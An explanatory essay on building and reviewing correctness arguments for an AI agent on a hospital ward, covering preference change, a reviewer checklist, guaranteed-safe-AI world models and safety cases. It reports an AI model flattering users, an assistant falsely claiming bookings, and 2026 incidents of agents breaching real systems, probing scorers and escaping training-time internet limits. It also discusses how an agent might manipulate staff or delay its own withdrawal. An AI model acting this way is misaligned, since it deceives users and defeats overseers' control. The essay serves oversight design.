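A related problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, a few days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. This suggests that ratings from real users can push a model towards pleasing people. It doesn't show that users' wishes changed, because people can reward flattery without wanting anything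 new.

### Changed wishes and changed reports

When the managers say four minutes is acceptable, they may care less about speed than they used to. They may care just as much but wrongly believe the delay is harmless. Or they may still want two minutes but be tired of arguing.

When Williams and colleagues' booking assistant falsely claimed to have booked a trip, users still wanted to travel, and they gave the assistant good ratings because they believed the claim. When it talked users out of going, it changed what they wanted. The ratings alone would not distinguish the two cases.

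Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that current methods for learning what people want tend to combine all of these into one reward function. They think designers should generally treat a change of belief separately from a change of preference. For example, designers could judge outcomes by what people would say if their beliefs were correct, so that the agent gains nothing by deceiving them.

Jureta is more sceptical and assumes that nobody can verify what another person wants. Someone who orders coffee with a friend may want the coffee, the conversation, or both. Jureta would therefore treat each requirement as a hypothesis that other people can test, and record where it came from. One of his projects aimed to remove brokers' bias from the price of road freight. The team turned this aim into a prediction that shippers would pay less than brokers had charged for similar loads.

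The hospital could do the same with its time limit. Suppose it chose two minutes because patients survived more often when nurses reached them within that time. It can check this against patient records without asking the managers what they want, then show them the figures and ask again. Suppose eight of ten managers had accepted four minutes, and five of those eight change their minds after seeing the figures. Those five had probably been mistaken about the risk. A secret ballot might show whether the other three meant what they said.

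Jureta also recommends letting stakeholders try a prototype early, so that they don't have to imagine what they will want. But trying the ward agent could change what the managers want, so the hospital should record their views and reasons before and after the trial.

### When advice may change what people want

Useful advice can change what people want. If the agent shows the managers sound evidence that two minutes is stricter than necessary, they may prefer to spend the nurses' time on something else. A rule against all influence would block this message along with the misleading ones. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to use an AI tutor or therapy chatbot. The hospital therefore needs a way to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

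Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed isn't enough, since the converted Bob would say yes. Another test is whether they would have made the change with better information and clearer thinking. Carroll and colleagues trace versions of this idea to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an all-knowing observer, and to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can question a manager under those conditions, but correcting particular false beliefs, as with the survival figures, is a modest step towards doing so.

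Unambiguous desirability is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to define legitimate influence. Suppose the agent proposes to replace five reminders with one. Managers who favour two minutes and managers who favour four would both prefer this to leaving things alone, so the proposal passes. Raising the limit fails because those who favour two minutes would object. However, the test becomes stricter as agents become more persuasive. A proposal fails if the person would object to it in any cognitive state they could reach, and an agent that could talk the managers into almost anything would make so many states reachable that almost no proposal would pass.

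People may also have wishes about how others influence them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one set of wishes to another, which their present model can't do directly. More simply, the hospital's managers can decide before the agent arrives that it may send them response times but may not argue for a different limit. The engineers can put this rule in S because it is about messages. The agent could still influence the managers by choosing which response times to send, so S should also fix the format and dates of those reports.

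This leaves the managers free to change the limit without the agent's help. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, most of AI's effect on opinion faded within months, so the hospital could make the managers wait and vote again after a period without messages from the agent. It could also give a vote to clinicians who have never received the agent's messages.

The engineers should date the requirement in their correctness argument. Their existing argument covers only R₀, which uses the two-minute limit. A four-minute limit is a new requirement, R₁, and needs its own argument. For as long as the agent runs, the hospital can report its results against both requirements, here 77% within two minutes and 91% within four.

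## Judging the finished correctness argument

Once the engineers finish their argument, someone else has to decide whether the ward can rely on it. A bad argument can be hard to spot because its logic may be valid and each statement may sound reasonable. A reviewer should ask these questions in order, since failing an early one often makes the later answers irrelevant.

1. Does the requirement have a date, a named owner and a number for every vague word?
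2. Does every statement have a mood and a guarantor?
3. Does the specification constrain only what the agent controls, and does something other than the agent enforce it?
4. Have the engineers restated every assumption that the agent can influence?
5. Does the requirement follow, and have the engineers met the proof obligations that stop the agent from succeeding by breaking its assumptions?
6. Does the evidence for each assumption come from a source that the agent cannot affect?
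7. Which events end the argument's validity, and who will notice them?

A guarantor is whatever makes a statement true, which may not be the person who vouches for it. When the head nurse vouches that alarms get a response, the guarantors are the nurses who respond. If the engineers can only name an assumption's guarantor as "the nurses, as long as the agent behaves", they haven't finished restating the assumption.

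### An argument that fails

Suppose the agent's supplier submits this argument for setting A, the one with the highest threshold:

- Requirement: in at least 90% of cardiac arrests, a nurse responds in time.
- Specification: the agent sounds the buzzer whenever the chest sound stays below the threshold for the set period, and keeps thresholds within the approved range.
- Assumptions: the agent detects 99% of arrests, nurses respond in time to 98% of alarms, the ward is quiet enough, and a staffing rule keeps a nurse on duty.
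- Conclusion: nurses respond in time to 0.99 × 0.98 = 97% of arrests.

The supplier supports the 98% figure with hospital records from before the agent was deployed and with a monthly summary in which the agent reports that responses are stable.

The arithmetic is right, and the requirement would follow if the assumptions were true. But "in time" could mean two minutes or four. The nurses guaranteed 98% under the old monitor, and nobody guarantees it under this agent. The specification allows needless buzzing, any number of messages and any rota. The engineers haven't revised any of the three assumptions the agent can influence, so it can meet its specification while making all three false.

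Both pieces of evidence fail. The agent can't alter the old records, but they describe nurses who had never worked with it, and the agent itself wrote the summary of the nurses who had. The supplier also doesn't name any event after which the argument would no longer hold. A reviewer who checked only the logic and the arithmetic would approve a ward where only 77% of arrests get a timely response, as the comparison of the three settings showed.

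### An argument that passes

The engineers could try again with setting B, for which their best estimate of success is 90.2%, but a careful reviewer would reject this version too. It leaves about a quarter of a percentage point for arrests when the ward is too loud or has no nurse, and the engineers would need more than three years of alarms to confirm the nurses' response rate that precisely.

They can make a sound argument for a lower figure. Suppose that, after several months without messages from the agent, the managers and clinicians vote to keep the two-minute limit but accept meeting it in 85% of arrests until better evidence is available. This is a new requirement, R₂, and the hospital keeps the original 90% on record as something nobody has yet shown.

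The new specification fixes the threshold at setting B and lets the agent sound the buzzer only when a chest goes quiet. The agent may send only messages that have no chime and whose wording the hospital has tested, and it may not propose rotas. The alarm hardware and the message system reject anything else, and the agent has no account that could change their settings.

| Assumption, provided the agent meets S | Guarantor | Who vouches | Evidence |
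|---|---|---|---|
| Setting B detects at least 96% of arrests | Heart sounds and the sensor | Alarm technician | Recordings of arrests from before the agent arrived |
| Nurses respond within two minutes to at least 93% of the alarms they can hear | Nurses | Head nurse | The buzzer's clock and bedside motion sensors |
| The ward is too loud in at most 1% of arrests | The building and the people in it | Alarm technician | Sound meter |
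| No nurse is on duty in at most 1% of arrests | Managers and nurses | Hospital manager | Door-badge records |

Detection and response together give 0.96 × 0.93 = 89.3%. Subtracting one percentage point for noise and one for missing staff leaves at least 87.3%, no matter how the failures overlap, so R₂ follows with some margin.

The lower target also makes the evidence practical to collect. If the true response rate is 94%, the hospital needs about 2,260 alarms to show that the rate exceeds 93% by two standard errors. At 30 alarms a day, this takes 11 weeks. The count should start only when habits have settled. If the rate closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its final level each week, as in the earlier example, it will be within half a percentage point of that level after 20 weeks.

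The hospital uses the bedside sensors because the agent can affect what they measure. But the agent must not be able to affect how the sensors record it or which records reach the reviewer, so the sensors need to store their data on a machine that the agent can't write to. Old recordings are good evidence for the detection share, because a stopped heart sounds the same whichever agent is listening, but they would be poor evidence for the nurses' response. The reviewer is also part of the chain of evidence, so the hospital should choose someone the agent can't message.

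### What ends the argument

The hospital agrees in advance that any of these events ends the argument's validity:

- The supplier replaces or retrains the AI model, or changes how it scores the agent.
- The agent gains a new tool or account.
- The hospital changes the buzzer, the time limit or the approved messages.
- False alarms average more than ten per shift over a week.
- Staff sickness rises above the highest level seen in the trial.

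A new model is on the list because the trial tested only what the old model did. The hardware enforces the same specification, but a new model might, for example, send the same approved messages ten times as often.

Sickness is included because a correctness argument can stop being valid through no fault of the agent. In the earlier example, winter illness alone cut the response rate to 85%. With 96% detection, success would be at most 81.6%, which does not satisfy even R₂.

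Someone other than the agent has to notice each event. The contract should require the supplier to tell the hospital about a new model, since the hospital may have no other way to find out. When an event occurs, the ward goes back to the old monitor until the engineers have revised the argument and a reviewer has approved it. Going back doesn't immediately undo the agent's effects on the nurses.

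With entailment, adding facts never removes a conclusion, so the derivation stays valid even after one of these events has made a premise false. Kaindl and Ferdigg describe a later version of the theory, by Jureta and colleagues, that replaces entailment with a *defeasible* consequence, which new information can overturn. A list of ending events serves a similar purpose and lets the engineers keep the simpler logic.

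### When isolation is one of the assumptions

Much of the evidence about an agent comes from tests, and most tests rely on the assumption that the agent can't reach anything outside the test environment. This assumption turned out to be false several times in 2026.

- OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had probably attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents appear to have made the assumption of isolation false themselves.
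- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Here the assumption was false from the start.
- OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). This agent made the assumption false.

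The classification depends on how the engineers word the assumption. In the third case, "The agent is not in contact with anything outside" was true until the agent acted, but "The agent cannot contact anything outside" was false from the start because a way out existed. An argument about a capable agent needs the second wording, and the fact that no earlier agent got out is weak evidence that it is true.

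A failure of isolation can also make the test's results unreliable. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). If an agent can learn about or influence its scoring, its score fails the sixth question on the checklist.

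### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods that resembles the classical correctness argument, with three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the safety specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

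The world model corresponds to the classical W, but the safety specification, despite its name, corresponds to R and not S, because it is about outcomes in the world. The world model is necessary for the same reason that Jackson needed facts about lifts. Without it, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs and can't show what those outputs will cause.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. At level 0, a world model's assumptions are implicit in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 it is a formally verified abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 needs no world model, because the system meets its safety specification in every possible world. This takes the unconditional reading of "indicative" to its limit, and few useful requirements could be met in every possible world. Verifiers range from level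 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check.

A high level for one component doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose the ward's world model includes heart sounds, the acoustics of the corridor and nurses who answer 98% of alarms whatever the agent does. A level 10 verifier could prove that setting A succeeds in 97% of arrests. The proof would be correct for a ward where the agent has no effect on nurses, but on the real ward setting A would still succeed in only 77% of arrests. If the model also leaves out the managers, the proof holds only if they keep the staffing rule.

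Such a model would not meet Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. In their example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely seems to have a low failure rate, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, so the estimate may no longer hold.

Their brief sketches of possible applications show how easy the omission is to make. The sketch for a self-driving car includes models of people and their preferences, but the one for a medical diagnosis agent lists models of the human body and environmental factors without including the doctors or patients who respond to its advice. If doctors stop checking the diagnoses because the agent is usually right, its mistakes will do more harm than a model of the body would predict.

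Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the safety specification to hold for all of them. The passing argument for the ward does this by assuming only that nurses answer at least 93% of the alarms they hear. The set has to include what nurses will actually do, but if it also includes nurses who answer no alarms, the verifier can't prove R₂.

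Errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a result proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one shift, with three shifts a day and ε = 0.001, this lower bound falls below 90% after 106 shifts, or about five weeks. The limit ε must also hold for the behaviour the agent actually chooses, not just for typical behaviour.

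### The sceptics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

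Dickson expects the most serious AI risks to be even harder to model, because they involve people. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone, engineers would have to know who will read it and what those readers will do with it. The engineers would also need detailed data about the starting state of the world. And someone who receives a proof about an online AI system can't tell whether the proof describes the system they are connected to. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need continuous physical inspection.

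Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder view. He likes formal verification and supports trying many approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

The main reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model has to be sound, not exact. For example, a model can correctly keep a temperature's predicted range below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus harms people would require simulating a whole human body. The reply proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be far easier to compute.

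A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce such a cautious model of human psychology. The post already concedes much of this point. It calls the approach unpromising for chatbots, and less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do unless their actions average out reliably. The post recommends applying the approach to electrical grids and supply chains instead.

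The reply's other safeguard is to monitor the system and switch to a simpler controller when the data stop matching the model. In one design, engineers verify only that the advanced controller keeps the system in a state the simpler one can recover from, and they may need to look just two steps ahead. This suits a machine that recovers quickly. On the ward, recovering from setting A would take about 40 weeks, so the monitor would have to detect the decline while it was still small. Returning to the old settings also would not restore a staffing rule that the managers had dropped.

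Dickson is right that nobody can prove how nurses or managers will behave, and the proposal's defenders don't seriously dispute it. His argument is weaker against claims that state their assumptions and give a margin for error. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but it doesn't show that building a better model is the best use of effort. The version of the ward's argument that passed gained most of its strength from removing the agent's ability to propose rotas and send untested messages, which left the engineers less human behaviour to predict.

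### Where the projects stand

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas in the literature discussed here. Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

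Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

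The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Software is a good place to start because much of its environment is also software, which engineers can inspect and which doesn't lose patience as people do. Ammann's longer list of possible applications includes healthcare delivery and triage, where the ward's problems would recur.

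Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and says that trust will then depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. That makes the first four questions on the checklist more important. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in 2025, still described verifiable models of an AI system's effects as "challenging to construct". It is too early to judge the results of ARIA's programme, which runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a funding call with quarterly cycles, the current one closing on 31 October 2026.

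### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers adopted them. A correctness argument can form part of a safety case, and the same checklist applies.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its argument does not cover companies that build products on those systems. The ward's supplier may be one of those companies, and a safety case for the underlying model would contain little about the hospital's nurses, its rotas or the tools the supplier has added. The hospital can use the developer's case as evidence about the model, but it needs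 its own argument about the ward.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, concerns a stage before deployment. The September incident happened during a training run, so an argument about training must consider the outside world even though the model has no users yet. A reviewer should ask what guarantees the model's isolation, who has tested that isolation, and whether the model can affect the logs. Training also changes the model continually, so "a new model" is too vague as an ending event. The developer could instead limit how much further training may take place before someone repeats the tests.

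### Revising the argument and accepting the risk

*From Failure to Alignment* treats the domain assumptions, the specification and the requirement as open to revision after a failure. Engineers can change the system, restate the requirement, or state more explicitly the conditions under which the system should work. Any of these can make the argument valid again, but they affect patients very differently. On the ward, for example, the engineers could limit the argument to daytime and report a better response rate without helping anyone at night. A reviewer should compare each version with the last one and ask who now covers the cases the engineers have left out.

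The hospital also has to decide who may accept the remaining risk. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, argue that agents can do work and produce evidence, but that this gives them no authority to accept risk. They distinguish organisations with one final authority from those where several people must each agree. An extra approval step doesn't count as independent if someone more senior can overrule it. They offer this as a theory that still needs testing. On their account, if the head nurse vouches for the ward's assumptions but the hospital's director can overrule her, her approval is only advisory.

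Wang and Liu also hold that running a system keeps testing the assumptions on which people accepted it. The head nurse may be the first to see that one of them has failed, when her staff begin to ignore the buzzer. If she has to persuade a committee before the ward can go back to the old monitor, and the agent can write to that committee, the agent may be able to delay losing its approval. The hospital can avoid this by letting her switch the ward back herself.
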